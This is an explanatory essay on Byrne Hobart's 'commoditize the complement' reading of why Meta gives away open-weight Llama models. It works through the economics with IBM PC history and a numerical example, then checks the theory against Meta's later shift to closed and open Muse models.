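# Byrne Hobart on why Meta releases open-weight AI models

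## What does it mean to commoditize a complement?

A company commoditizes a complement when it turns a product that goes with its own into a cheap, interchangeable one, so that more of the profit comes to the company. This strategy is a common explanation for why a firm with shareholders would spend heavily on something and then give it away. Byrne Hobart used it in July 2024 to explain, in part, why Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets anyone download its Llama family of AI language models. Meta's later changes in strategy have tested that explanation.

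Hobart founded and writes The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology, and has worked at Yahoo, digital advertising agencies and the hedge fund SAC Capital. He often writes about how companies capture profit. He discussed the strategy directly in *Why Does "Commoditize the Complement" Work?* (May 2020), and by June 2023 he had connected the phrase with AI in an item headed "Commoditizing the Complement in AI Hardware", part of the newsletter issue *Starbucks*.

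### Complements, substitutes and open weights

Hobart has defined complements in two nearly equivalent ways. In *What are Complements?*, a post for the companion newsletter Capital Gains, two goods are complements when having more of one increases demand for the other, as bread and peanut butter make jelly more useful. In The Diff's *Information as a Universal Complement and Universal Substitute*, A and B are complements if a fall in the price of A raises demand for B, all else being equal. For example, cheaper petrol raises demand for cars, especially those that use a lot of fuel. A substitute is a product that buyers switch to when another gets more expensive, so a fall in its price takes customers away from the other product, as streaming took viewers away from scheduled television.

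The strategy depends on the price version, but the sandwich version shows a limit of the strategy. A knife is also a complement of jelly, but a second knife doesn't sell more jelly. A company can be right that a product complements its own and still gain very little when that product becomes even more abundant.

When a company gives away an AI model, it usually gives away the model's weights, or parameters. These are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, run and adjust on their own machines. Open-source software offers more, because programmers can use its human-readable source code to rebuild the program and change any part of it. The publisher of an open-weight model may keep the training data and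 code private, and nobody can work out from the weights alone how to reproduce them. A closed model stays on computers its owner controls, and customers can use it only through the owner's products or a paid interface.

Open weights affect prices in much the same way as full open source. Once the weights are out, any hosting company can sell inference on the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the computers. Using a "free" model therefore still costs money, but nobody can charge much for the model itself.

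### Spolsky's rule and Gwern's generalisation

The slogan comes from Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, who wrote on his website in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." He argued that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, so a company should want its complements to be as cheap as possible. The lowest price that sellers can sustain is the commodity price, which arises when many competitors offer goods that buyers can't tell apart.

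Spolsky was trying to explain why large public companies were paying programmers to write open-source software. In his account, IBM was turning into a consulting firm, and consulting sells better when the business software that goes with it is cheap. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell the server software that browsers connect to.

*Laws of Tech*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, turns the rule into a general account of technology markets. A finished product such as a smartphone depends on a stack of layers (chips, operating system, apps, network), each necessary and none sufficient. The technology doesn't determine how the makers of these layers divide the money. One company can try to own every layer, but that takes a great deal of capital and invites antitrust trouble. Or it can dominate one layer and encourage enough competition in the neighbouring ones that prices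 there fall to cost and no rival monopolist can emerge. The whole product then gets cheaper, more people buy it, and most of the gain goes to the company whose layer nobody else can supply.

Gwern adds a defensive motive that Spolsky only touches on. A company may fund a free alternative in a neighbouring layer because it fears someone else will take control there and start charging. This makes the account more realistic but also harder to test. Gwern's examples range from credit cards to restaurant bookings and black-market websites, and a pattern that covers both offensive and defensive moves in all of these will fit most things a big company might do. The pattern explains a particular decision only if one can say what evidence would have counted against that explanation.

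The strategy also has a drawback, which Gwern mentions in a footnote. Suppliers with almost no profit can't pay for new technology. Apple, for example, has apparently had to make large loans to hardware makers to get the materials and manufacturing methods it wants.

### Two cases from the early PC

IBM built its first Personal Computer, launched in August 1981, from off-the-shelf parts and published a manual documenting how they connected. Any manufacturer that followed the manual could sell compatible add-ons. According to Spolsky, many companies were soon selling memory cards, hard drives, graphics cards and printers. Competition kept these add-ons cheap, which made people more willing to buy a PC.

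Spolsky says this was IBM's goal, but he may be overstating how deliberate it was. Gwern quotes David Bradley, an engineer on the PC team, who gave a plainer reason: experience had taught the team that even a company of IBM's size couldn't develop all the hardware and software a personal computer needed. The team was also in a hurry. According to *The IBM PC, Part 3* (2012), from Jimmy Maher's history of computer games, the plan allowed one year from start to announcement. The add-ons became cheap, whether or not IBM intended it, so the outcome supports the economics but is weak evidence of motive. Spolsky half-admits this in the case of Netscape, where he suspects the developers hit on the right strategy by coincidence.

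The second case involves the same machine. IBM needed an operating system for it and turned to Microsoft, then a small supplier of programming languages. In September 1980 Bill Gates offered to provide one, on the condition that Microsoft would license its software to IBM rather than sell it. IBM signed in November. Microsoft had no suitable system of its own, so it licensed one from a small hardware firm called Seattle Computer Products. In July 1981 it bought the system outright for $50,000 from the firm, which Maher notes was short of cash.

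Spolsky adds the most important detail, that IBM's licence was not exclusive. Compaq and other firms soon built legal copies of the PC, helped by IBM's own documentation, and Microsoft could license the same operating system to all of them. PC makers were now in the same position as the add-on makers before them. In the Smithsonian Institution's *Transcript of a Video History Interview with Mr. William "Bill" Gates*, Gates recalls a race to build the fastest, cheapest and most portable machine. Sales volumes rose rapidly, and prices began to fall from the $3,000 to $4,000 of the early models. Every machine needed an operating system, and by 1991, Maher writes, MS-DOS was earning Microsoft more than $200 million a year.

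IBM had made its complements cheap, and then another company did the same to IBM's PC. IBM later tried to regain control with Micro Channel, a patented design for connecting add-ons that rivals could use only under licence, but the attempt failed. In his lecture slides *Innovation, Components, and Complements* (2003), Hal Varian, an economist then at Berkeley, asked what would have happened if IBM had kept the hardware proprietary and encouraged competition among operating systems. IBM would presumably have had a good chance of ending up in Microsoft's position.

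### A worked example

The arithmetic behind this dates to 1838, when the French economist Augustin Cournot imagined one company with a monopoly on copper and another with a monopoly on zinc, both selling to makers of brass. He asked what would happen to the price of brass if the two merged. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* retells the problem, and a simple numerical example can show how it works.

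Suppose buyers need one unit each of products A and M, neither product costs anything to make, and each has a single seller. The number of pairs sold is 12 minus the combined price. If A's price is a and M's price is m, A's seller earns a × (12 − a − m), which is highest when a = (12 − m) / 2. Likewise, M's seller earns the most when m = (12 − a) / 2. The only prices at which neither seller would gain by changing its own price are 4 and 4. Buyers then pay 8 for a pair, 4 pairs sell, and each seller earns 16.

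Neither seller gains by cutting its price alone. If A's seller cuts its price to 3, it sells 5 units and earns 15. If M's seller cuts its price to 3 instead, A's seller, still charging 4, sells 5 units and earns 20. As Varian points out, a cut in your complement's price always raises your profit, but a cut in your own may not.

Now let M become free. The best price for A is 6, at which 6 units sell and A's seller earns 36.

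| | Price of A | Price of M | Pairs sold | A's seller earns | M's seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolists | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| M is free | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| One owner of both | 6 for the pair | (included) | 6 | 36 in total | (same owner) |

When M is free, A's seller earns 20 more, so it would pay up to 20 to make M free, including any cost of building it itself. M's owner loses 16, while buyers gain because they pay 6 for the pair instead of 8. The last row of the table shows Cournot's merger. A single owner would choose the combined price p that maximizes p × (12 − p), which is again 6, and would earn 36. A's seller therefore earns as much when M is free as it would if it owned both products.

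The example is symmetrical, so if A had become free instead, M's owner would have collected the 36. Each seller wants the other's product to be cheap, and IBM lost roughly this contest.

Varian lists five ways to lower a complement's price. A company can buy the firm that makes the complement, share revenue with it, agree with it that both will cut prices, help it lower its costs, or commoditize the complement. In his 2003 slides, commoditizing includes pushing for standards and entering the other firm's market to start competition. A company that trains an AI model and publishes the weights would be entering the market in this way.

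### When it works

The example assumes that M is a complement of A. In AI this is often the hardest thing to establish. Gwern remarks that for Google, which depends on search advertising, AI is "a complement right up until it's a substitute". A model that helps people search gives Google more searches to sell ads against, but if it answers their questions directly, they no longer look at the ads. In that case, making models free would reduce demand for Google's main product.

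Hobart sees information in general as both a complement and a substitute. One laptop could now handle the daily share trading that once occupied hundreds of people on the floor of the New York exchange. Yet finance's share of American employment rose in the 1970s and has been roughly stable since the mid-1980s, because cheaper trades led to more trades and more complicated ones. Whether a new technology complements or replaces an old business has to be worked out case by case. Company statements are of limited help because, Hobart warns, firms have a strong incentive to pretend that they complement whatever theme is popular with investors.

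The free version also has to be good enough. Suppose a free M exists, but every buyer would pay 1 more for the original. The original's owner can then charge at most 1, and A's seller charges 5.50, sells 5.5 units and earns 30.25, most of the 36 it would earn if the free version were equally good. If buyers would pay 4 more for the original, the free version changes nothing, because the original's owner was already charging only 4. How much a free product lowers the price of a paid one therefore depends on the quality gap between them.

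Products are less interchangeable when switching between them is difficult. Spolsky observed that StarOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, wasn't really interchangeable with it because switching took time and effort. A hard drive from an IBM computer, by contrast, worked perfectly well in a Dell.

Finally, A's seller must keep its own market power. If rivals can copy A, its price also falls towards cost, and only buyers benefit from a free M. Spolsky uses Sun Microsystems, which made its money from hardware, as a warning. Sun promoted free software, which suited a hardware company, but it also promoted Java, a system for running the same program on any machine, which made hardware more interchangeable. He asked how Sun would make a profit once both hardware and software were commodities. Sun later declined, and Oracle agreed to buy it in 2009.

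Gwern's example from AI is Stability AI, which paid for the development of the Stable Diffusion image generators and released them for anyone to use. The company hoped to sell hosting and customisation, but few customers wanted either from Stability. It had commoditized its own product, and the gains went to specialised competitors, cheap cloud hosts and hobbyists. Gwern contrasts Stability with Google, Facebook and the chip maker Nvidia, which release many models and datasets but make their money from advertising or hardware. Companies that sell access to models directly, such as OpenAI, tend to release less, Gwern adds.

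## Why did Meta give Llama away, according to Hobart?

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models whose largest member has 405 billion parameters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter defending the decision to give it away. Hobart responded that month with *Meta's Open-Source AI Economics, Re-Revisited*, an essay in The Diff. Most of the essay discusses why Meta could build such a model more cheaply than others and why openness might make it cheaper to run. The complement argument takes up a few sentences near the end, in a paragraph that also covers several other motives.

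### What Llama cost Meta

Hobart starts with Meta's surplus of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. Meta had bought more than it turned out to need for Reels, the short videos it added to Instagram and Facebook, and it used the spare ones for language models.

Zuckerberg had told the story a little differently in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Meta had started recommending videos from accounts that people didn't follow, so its software had to choose among hundreds of millions of candidates instead of thousands. A shortage of GPUs slowed its effort to catch up with TikTok. Zuckerberg decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the feed, then double the order in case something else came along. By this account the surplus was deliberate, so part of its price is a cost of Llama. If Meta had instead overestimated what Reels needed,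 Llama would have been a way to get some use out of a mistake.

Meta's chips were also in use. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the 405-billion-parameter model was taking up Meta's training GPUs, and that Meta had stopped training a smaller Llama while it was still improving, partly to free GPUs for Llama 4 experiments.

Hobart estimates that Meta used 16,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, worth about $480 million, or $30,000 each. Meta's Llama Team confirmed in its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), that it used up to 16,000 at once, in a cluster of 24,000. But $480 million is the price of the hardware, which Meta still had afterwards. According to the paper, training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and each chip performed about 400 trillion a second. That comes to roughly 26 million chip-hours, or about ten weeks on 16,000 chips. If a chip lasts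 four years, the run used up less than 5% of the chips' working life, worth a little over $20 million at Hobart's price.

This rough figure leaves out electricity, networking, staff and all the experiments before the final run. In Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, Spisak, who led product management for generative AI at Meta, said only that Llama 3 was "very expensive". Still, the calculation supports Hobart's general point. For a company that already had the chips, the final training run cost far less than the headline number suggests.

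Running that many chips together is hard, Hobart notes, because of a wide range of small problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and sorts them into 18 causes. Hobart attributes about 60% of them to GPUs. The paper's figure is 58.7%, although the counts in its table give 64%. Meta's engineers had automated so much of the recovery that they had to step in significantly only three times. A company with the same chips but less experience would probably have got less out of them.

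### Filtering and synthetic data

Hobart sees Meta's other advantage as practice at sorting content. Google has plenty too, but he thinks Meta has probably had more practice than anyone at instantly deciding whether to put a user's post at the top of a feed or hide it from almost everybody. Choosing text to train a model on is a similar job, because the company has to collect a huge amount of obscure material and keep only what is useful.

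Meta's paper supports this only in part. The Llama Team credited better and more varied data, and greater scale, for most of its progress since Llama 2. It also excluded websites that Meta's safety standards ranked as harmful. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mostly describes methods that any well-funded lab could use, even without a social network. The team deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, and trained software to recognise the kind of text that Wikipedia cites. It used Llama 2 to rate the quality of web pages, then trained smaller, faster models to reproduce those ratings. Hobart may be right about the skills of Meta's staff, but the paper doesn't show that experience with feeds gave Llama an edge.

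Hobart also discusses synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate for training. Some researchers had recently argued that models trained on other models' output end up producing nonsense. Hobart replied that even if this can happen, synthetic data may still work in some cases, and pointed out that Meta used it for narrow tasks where it could check quality. Meta's experience fits both views. Training the largest Llama on its own output didn't help, and sometimes made it worse. So the team had Llama write programs, ran them through automatic tests and returned the failures with error messages for another try. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The team produced about a million training dialogues this way, for less than it would have cost to pay people to write them.

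The finished model came close to the best closed ones, as the complement argument requires. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the largest Llama 87.3%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 89.1% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.9%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Llama scored 51.1%, GPT-4o 53.6% and Claude 59.4%.

### A bet on software

A company trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Hobart expects inference to grow faster than training as AI matures, partly because new models cost more to train and older ones are already good enough for many jobs. Inference costs matter especially to Meta. Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta probably needs much more inference, relative to training, than most other AI companies because so many people use its products.

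Inference can get cheaper through better chips or better software. Hobart argues that designing special chips makes sense for a company that charges for its own model or for a very large cloud host, because either one can keep the savings. But if there are many software tricks for running a model efficiently, each suited to a different use, then a model that anyone can download and modify will tend to be cheaper. Its price also doesn't have to cover the cost of designing chips. Hobart concludes that Meta is betting that the big savings will come from software, in which case open models would win.

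Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, contains an example of such a saving. It reports that the Llama Team more than doubled the speed of generating candidate answers for training by managing the chips' memory with PagedAttention, a method that outside researchers had published in 2023. But a closed lab can apply the same published method to its own models. Open models gain an advantage only from improvements that require access to the weights, or that programmers make for a popular open model first.

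Zuckerberg had told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps more than $100 billion, so running models 10% more efficiently would save billions. He cited the Open Compute Project as a precedent. Meta published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres, other companies adopted them, and suppliers made the equipment in larger volumes. Prices fell, which he said saved Meta billions.

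Those savings were on hardware, however, so the precedent supports openness in general more than it supports Hobart's distinction between chips and software. Meta was also investing in both. By April 2024 it had designed its own chips to run the systems that rank and recommend content, which freed its Nvidia GPUs for training.

### Why train a model at all?

Hobart points out that Meta could have saved more by not training a model than by reusing its chips and data to train one, so he looks at what Meta hoped to gain.

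Hobart begins with a reason from Zuckerberg's letter. Meta depends on phones whose software Apple and Google control, and Zuckerberg called working under Apple's restrictions "one of my formative experiences". He complained about Apple's fees, its rules and the features it had blocked. He had told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the blocked features upset him more than the money, and that building a model was worth it to avoid ending up in the same position with AI. Hobart treats this as a strategic reason whose financial return can't be measured directly.

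This explains why Meta would want its own model better than why it would publish it, since a private Llama would also have kept Meta independent. Zuckerberg argued in the letter that a model needs an ecosystem of tools, efficiency improvements and chip optimisations, which wouldn't develop if Meta were the only user. Llama would then do no better, he argued, than the closed versions of Unix, an older operating system that lost out to the free Linux.

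John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was unconvinced. He asked which innovations Apple had blocked, and why Meta hadn't released them on Android, where the rules are looser. He also thought programming languages might be a better analogy than Linux, because dozens coexist and all are open source. If he is right, open models could do well without Llama becoming the standard Zuckerberg wanted.

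Another possible motive is spite, which Hobart thinks is worth considering but not dwelling on. His more charitable version is that big technology companies may only be able to make a limited number of strategic moves at once, so a rival that is defending itself in AI isn't attacking somewhere else. He writes that some of Apple's privacy changes make much more sense as an attempt to hurt Meta, which earns a great deal from iPhone users.

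Meta could also gain political goodwill. Hobart mentions that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency, had spoken well of open models. In a speech two days after the release of Llama 3.1, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she did say that open-weight models could lower start-ups' costs and protect them from the whims of closed labs. But she also warned about companies that use openness to attract developers and then close up once they dominate. One of her examples was Meta, which the FTC was suing. She said Meta had let outside developers connect their apps to Facebook, then restricted access for those that challenged it.

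Khan was also wary of restrictive licences, and Llama's licence limited use by the largest companies. Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon resold the model, Meta should get a share of the revenue. Releasing Llama may have made some regulators friendlier to Meta, but Khan's speech suggests that they wouldn't accept its openness without checking it.

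Hobart then lists the "classic reasons" for releasing open-source software: outside programmers contribute code, developers settle on a platform they know, and talented people want to work for the company. Zuckerberg had given investors a very similar list on Meta's February earnings call (Meta, 2024). He also expected outside scrutiny to make the software safer and more efficient, VentureBeat reported.

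Spisak told Sequoia Capital how this had worked with PyTorch, Meta's open-source software for building AI models. Researchers outside Meta published new designs for image recognition as PyTorch code. Because Meta used PyTorch internally, it could easily import and evaluate their code. Meta could get this kind of help even if Llama had no effect on the price of closed models.

### Where complements come in

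Hobart discusses complements at two levels, starting with the general strategy, which he bluntly describes as destroying the monopoly next to your own business. He doesn't say whose monopoly Meta was trying to destroy, though a closed lab that came to dominate AI would be the obvious candidate. He thinks it may be healthy for the industry if every company is as likely to make such an attack as to face one, but he adds that "these are not purely selfless decisions".

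Hobart ends the essay with a more specific argument about content. Meta, he writes, depends more than any other business on sorting through text, images and video and showing each user a ranked list of what they want to see. When content becomes much cheaper to produce, good curation becomes more valuable. In the earlier example, Meta's feed is product A, content is product M, and an AI model is a tool for making M.

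Hobart seems to like this argument best. He contrasts it with the classic reasons, using a "but", and says his newsletter has made it before. He doesn't estimate how much more valuable curation would become, or how much of that increase Llama would cause. He also doesn't say whether Meta would have released the model without this motive.

Hobart disclosed below the essay that he was "Long META", meaning he owned Meta shares, so he had a financial reason to look favourably on the company's spending. That is a reason to prefer the parts of his argument that others can check. His argument could still be right, and the essay isn't especially flattering to Meta, since it includes spite among the company's possible motives.

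### Zuckerberg's and Thompson's explanations

In the letter, Zuckerberg also argued that Meta would lose little by releasing Llama. He wrote that AI would stay so competitive that releasing any one model wouldn't give away much of a technical lead over the next best model. And Meta, unlike the closed labs, didn't make its money by selling access to models, so a free Llama wouldn't undercut its revenue. Hobart's discussion of spare chips also helps explain why Meta gave up little, but he looks at what Meta spent to make Llama, whereas Zuckerberg looks at what it lost by releasing it.

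The letter also made a public-interest case. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's claim that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies from concentrating power. He was still warning about concentrated control in an August 2026 essay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hobart largely ignores this argument. Zuckerberg didn't mention antitrust goodwill or the value of curating cheap content, neither of which would have fit well with the letter's public-interest case.

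Zuckerberg had been more open about self-interest in April. When Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether he would give away a model that cost $10 billion, Zuckerberg said he would "as long as it's helping us". He added that the calculation would be harder if the model became more of the product itself, because Meta would then be commoditizing itself. Gwern says Stability AI made this mistake. Zuckerberg didn't think Meta was in that position yet, but he named a condition under which it might stop giving models away, which Hobart doesn't do in his essay.

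Two days after the release, Spisak told Sequoia Capital that models were becoming a commodity and that Meta would make its money from products, including its assistant, Meta AI, and new features in Instagram and WhatsApp. This is also a complement argument, but it relies on Meta building good AI products. In Hobart's version, Meta can profit from other people's use of AI even if its own assistant is unpopular.

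Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies in the newsletter Stratechery, made the argument closest to Hobart's. In *Meta and Open*, from April 2024, he argued that Meta competes for people's time and attention, and that its whole business already relies on content being a commodity. If creating content becomes a commodity too, Meta has more material to show. Thompson had applied this idea to open models as early as May 2023, when he predicted the release of Llama 2.

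The two writers differ on how Meta gains. Thompson expects people to publish much of what they make with AI on Meta's platforms, so Meta benefits from the extra content. Hobart expects the abundance of content to make selection more valuable, which places greater demands on Meta's ranking systems.

Stratechery also gives more weight to defence. Thompson argues that Meta doesn't need the best model as long as no closed model wins. He compares Llama with Android, which Google gave away so that no other company could come between it and its users. Google pays Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on its devices, which include about 30% of the world's smartphones. Thompson thinks Google would almost certainly pay much more without Android and the Chrome browser. This is one way to value a free product, but neither he nor Hobart makes a similar estimate of what a dominant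 AI lab could have charged Meta.

Zuckerberg's letter described his belief in open ecosystems as partly "philosophical". Thompson had already written in Stratechery that Meta was not taking a philosophical stand. The company used "open" to mean published specifications for data centres, source code for PyTorch, a licensed operating system for headsets and downloadable weights for Llama. In his view, Meta will be open wherever that helps it get more from its investments, improves their performance or hurts a competitor. This claim is easier to test than Hobart's list of motives, because it implies that Meta would close its models if openness stopped bringing these benefits.

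## Does Hobart's reading fit what Meta did next?

Less than two years after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta kept its best new model closed. Four months later it went back to publishing weights. A search turned up no comment by Hobart on either move, though he may have commented in the subscriber-only part of The Diff. This section therefore uses his 2024 argument, which may not reflect his current view.

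### The leak and the licence

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights for the first version of Llama only to researchers who applied, and only for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan, and Meta sent takedown notices to limit their spread. If Meta had already planned to make AI models cheap, it would have had little reason to object.

Meta went further in July 2023, though the leak didn't force it to, by releasing Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. By then outside programmers had written llama.cpp, a program for running Llama on ordinary computers, so Meta had some evidence of what it could gain. It may have found the strategy by accident and then chosen to continue it.

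The new licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out to ask Meta for permission to use it. Only a handful of companies were that big, including Google and Apple. Everyone else could still host Llama and compete on price, so the clause did little to stop models from getting cheaper. But if low prices were all Meta wanted, it would have welcomed the largest cloud companies as hosts.

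The clause suggests that Meta also wanted a share of their revenue, as Zuckerberg had said, or a way to keep Llama from its strongest rivals. M.G. Siegler, in *Why Buy the Llama When You Can Get the Model For Free?*, later wished Meta "good luck" in getting rivals to help with its AI costs. Keeping Llama from rivals would fix a weakness in Hobart's curation argument. The argument applies to YouTube and TikTok as much as to Instagram, and Meta had no reason to give the owners of competing feeds a free model.

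### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive, but "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the statement on his blog.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and wasn't the leading model. In Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, Thompson called it disappointing and "in at least one case, deceptive". Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking of chatbots and published a different one. Zuckerberg responded by spending heavily on new staff, including Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and setting up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

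In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. He wrote that safety would be critical and that Meta would be thoughtful about what it made open, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. Safety is a real reason for caution, because a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. But Meta had also just spent heavily to catch up, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the results to itself.

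The new division's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 and described it in *Introducing Muse Spark* as able to reason about both text and images. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that can run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta had trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, in this case Muse Spark's. Muse Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which Willison preferred to the "janky Llama licenses of old".

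Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta released the weights nine weeks later, on 15 October, with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This was the promised model under a new name, as the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time.

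By then it was no longer Meta's best model. Muse Spark 1.3 was already out, and a few days earlier Meta had unveiled two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026) ranked these behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard tests and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

Muse Spark Open also has a stricter licence than Muse Glimmer. According to Lambert, a company that uses it in a product and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. Many mid-sized companies earn that much, which is $240 million a year, whereas almost nobody had 700 million users. Lambert thinks such clauses are meant to get a share of the revenue when other companies resell inference. He expects many developers to ignore the licence, but considers it an unnecessary risk for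 a lab that is trying to win users back.

In 2025 Zuckerberg treated safety as a reason to be careful about openness. In August 2026 his *The Future is for Everyone* described "balance of power as the foundation of safety", which makes safety a reason to spread AI widely. Some of the earlier caution remained. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training before release, which Lambert estimates lowered its score on a widely used index of model ability by one point. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Still, it is awkward that his safety argument reversed at the same time as the company's plans.

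### Complement or substitute?

Hobart's curation argument depends on AI supplying Meta's apps with content. But people can also spend their time talking to a chatbot, which leaves Meta with no content to rank and no feed to put ads in.

This dispute predates Muse. In April 2024, a commentator called Ate-a-Pi argued that Meta's biggest threat was Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, and that a free Llama would undercut it. In *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, Mowshowitz (2024) expected Llama to help Character.AI instead, because the company could use it to improve its own product, while people's friends would stay the same.

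They also disagreed about moderation. Ate-a-Pi thought releasing Llama would make Meta's moderation easier, since outsiders would find problems first. Mowshowitz called this "insane" and thought giving everyone better AI would make moderation much harder. If Mowshowitz is right, the flood of content that makes Meta's sorting more valuable also makes it more expensive, which Hobart doesn't mention.

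AI video further complicates Hobart's reading. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated clips, and within days OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making such clips and scrolling through other people's. Sora's users could find an audience without using Instagram, although many of their clips ended up there anyway. A company that makes a good content tool can add a feed to it and compete with Meta at curation too.

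Both effects can happen at once. Suppose cheap content makes an hour on Instagram worth 10% more to Meta, but people spend 10% less time there. Meta's revenue from Instagram would then be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times what it was, or 1% less. Neither Hobart nor Mowshowitz estimates either number. The decision to publish depends only on how much publishing contributes to each effect, and ChatGPT would compete for people's time whether or not Meta published its weights.

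Thompson has since offered a reason to release open weights that holds even if chatbots are substitutes. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, written the week after Muse Spark came out, he urged Meta to open the model. He argued that a free model close to the frontier would hurt other frontier labs most, by reducing their pricing power and increasing the competition they face for computing capacity. They would then find it harder to keep serving consumers, and Meta could take that market.

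Hobart's curation argument is that Meta gains from cheap AI, whereas Thompson argues that it gains from having weaker rivals. Hobart comes closer to Thompson's view when he suggests that a rival on the defensive isn't attacking elsewhere. Zuckerberg's August essay also fits Thompson's view. In it he presented Meta as the lab for individuals and wrote that most other labs build AI for companies and governments (quoted in Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*).

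Zuckerberg's essay doesn't directly support the curation argument. It uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never mentions advertising, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. The omission is weak evidence, though, since an executive making a public-interest case would probably leave out advertising whatever his motives.

### Is it worth billions?

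IBM made its add-ons cheap by publishing a manual. But in 2024 Zuckerberg was talking about spending perhaps more than $100 billion on AI, and it's natural to doubt that a cheaper complement could be worth close to that much.

One response is to think of the spending as insurance. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern calls commoditization a cheaper way to "buy insurance" than owning every layer. The spending would then lower Meta's chance of losing its business to whoever controls the next platform, even if the feed never earns more money.

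A rough calculation shows how much spending this argument can justify. Meta was worth about $1.2 trillion in April 2024. Suppose that a dominant AI company could destroy a quarter of that, or $300 billion. Spending $1 billion on a free model is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that loss by a third of a percentage point, which seems plausible. Spending $100 billion would have to reduce it by 33 points, which seems much less plausible.

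But most of the $100 billion would also pay for recommendations, advertising and Meta's own assistant, so giving models away wasn't the reason for spending it. Once Meta has trained a model for those purposes, publishing it only means giving up some revenue and helping competitors, which its value as insurance can easily justify. Mowshowitz argued in 2024 that putting AI into Facebook and Instagram was a good business reason to invest in it, but also an argument against releasing the weights.

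The weakness of the insurance argument is that it can justify almost any premium, because nobody knows the odds. But it has a testable implication, which is that Meta has little reason to pay for the best model, since a free model meant to spoil a rival's monopoly only has to be good enough. Llama 3.1 fits this well because it came close to the closed models without beating them, but Zuckerberg's ambition for Llama 4 to lead does not. In October 2026 Meta gave the two jobs to separate models. Muse Wonder competes at the frontier and stays closed, while Lambert described Muse Spark Open as "good enough" for the growing market in open models.

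Alternatively, Zuckerberg may believe in openness and never have needed it to make financial sense. In *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a blogger accepts that the leaders of open labs are sincere, but suspects that they would stop or cut back if that were more profitable. Meta's record supports that suspicion. The company kept Muse Spark closed for six months, then released a version it had already surpassed.

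### The cost of chips already bought

Hobart's explanation of how Meta could afford Llama relies on chips Meta already owned, but an idea in Thompson's 2026 essay weakens it. The marginal cost of running a chip, mainly electricity, is small compared with its price, so any company that owns AI chips will use them. The cost that matters is the opportunity cost, the value of the chips' best alternative use.

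Thompson's example is Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, had missed investors' expectations. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said Azure would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online over two quarters. Microsoft had given many of them to its own products and researchers instead.

By the same reasoning, using Meta's spare GPUs for Llama was cheap only if Meta had nothing better to do with them. Thompson instead argues that Meta is unusual because it has no cloud or business-software customers to turn away, so serving consumers has no opportunity cost.

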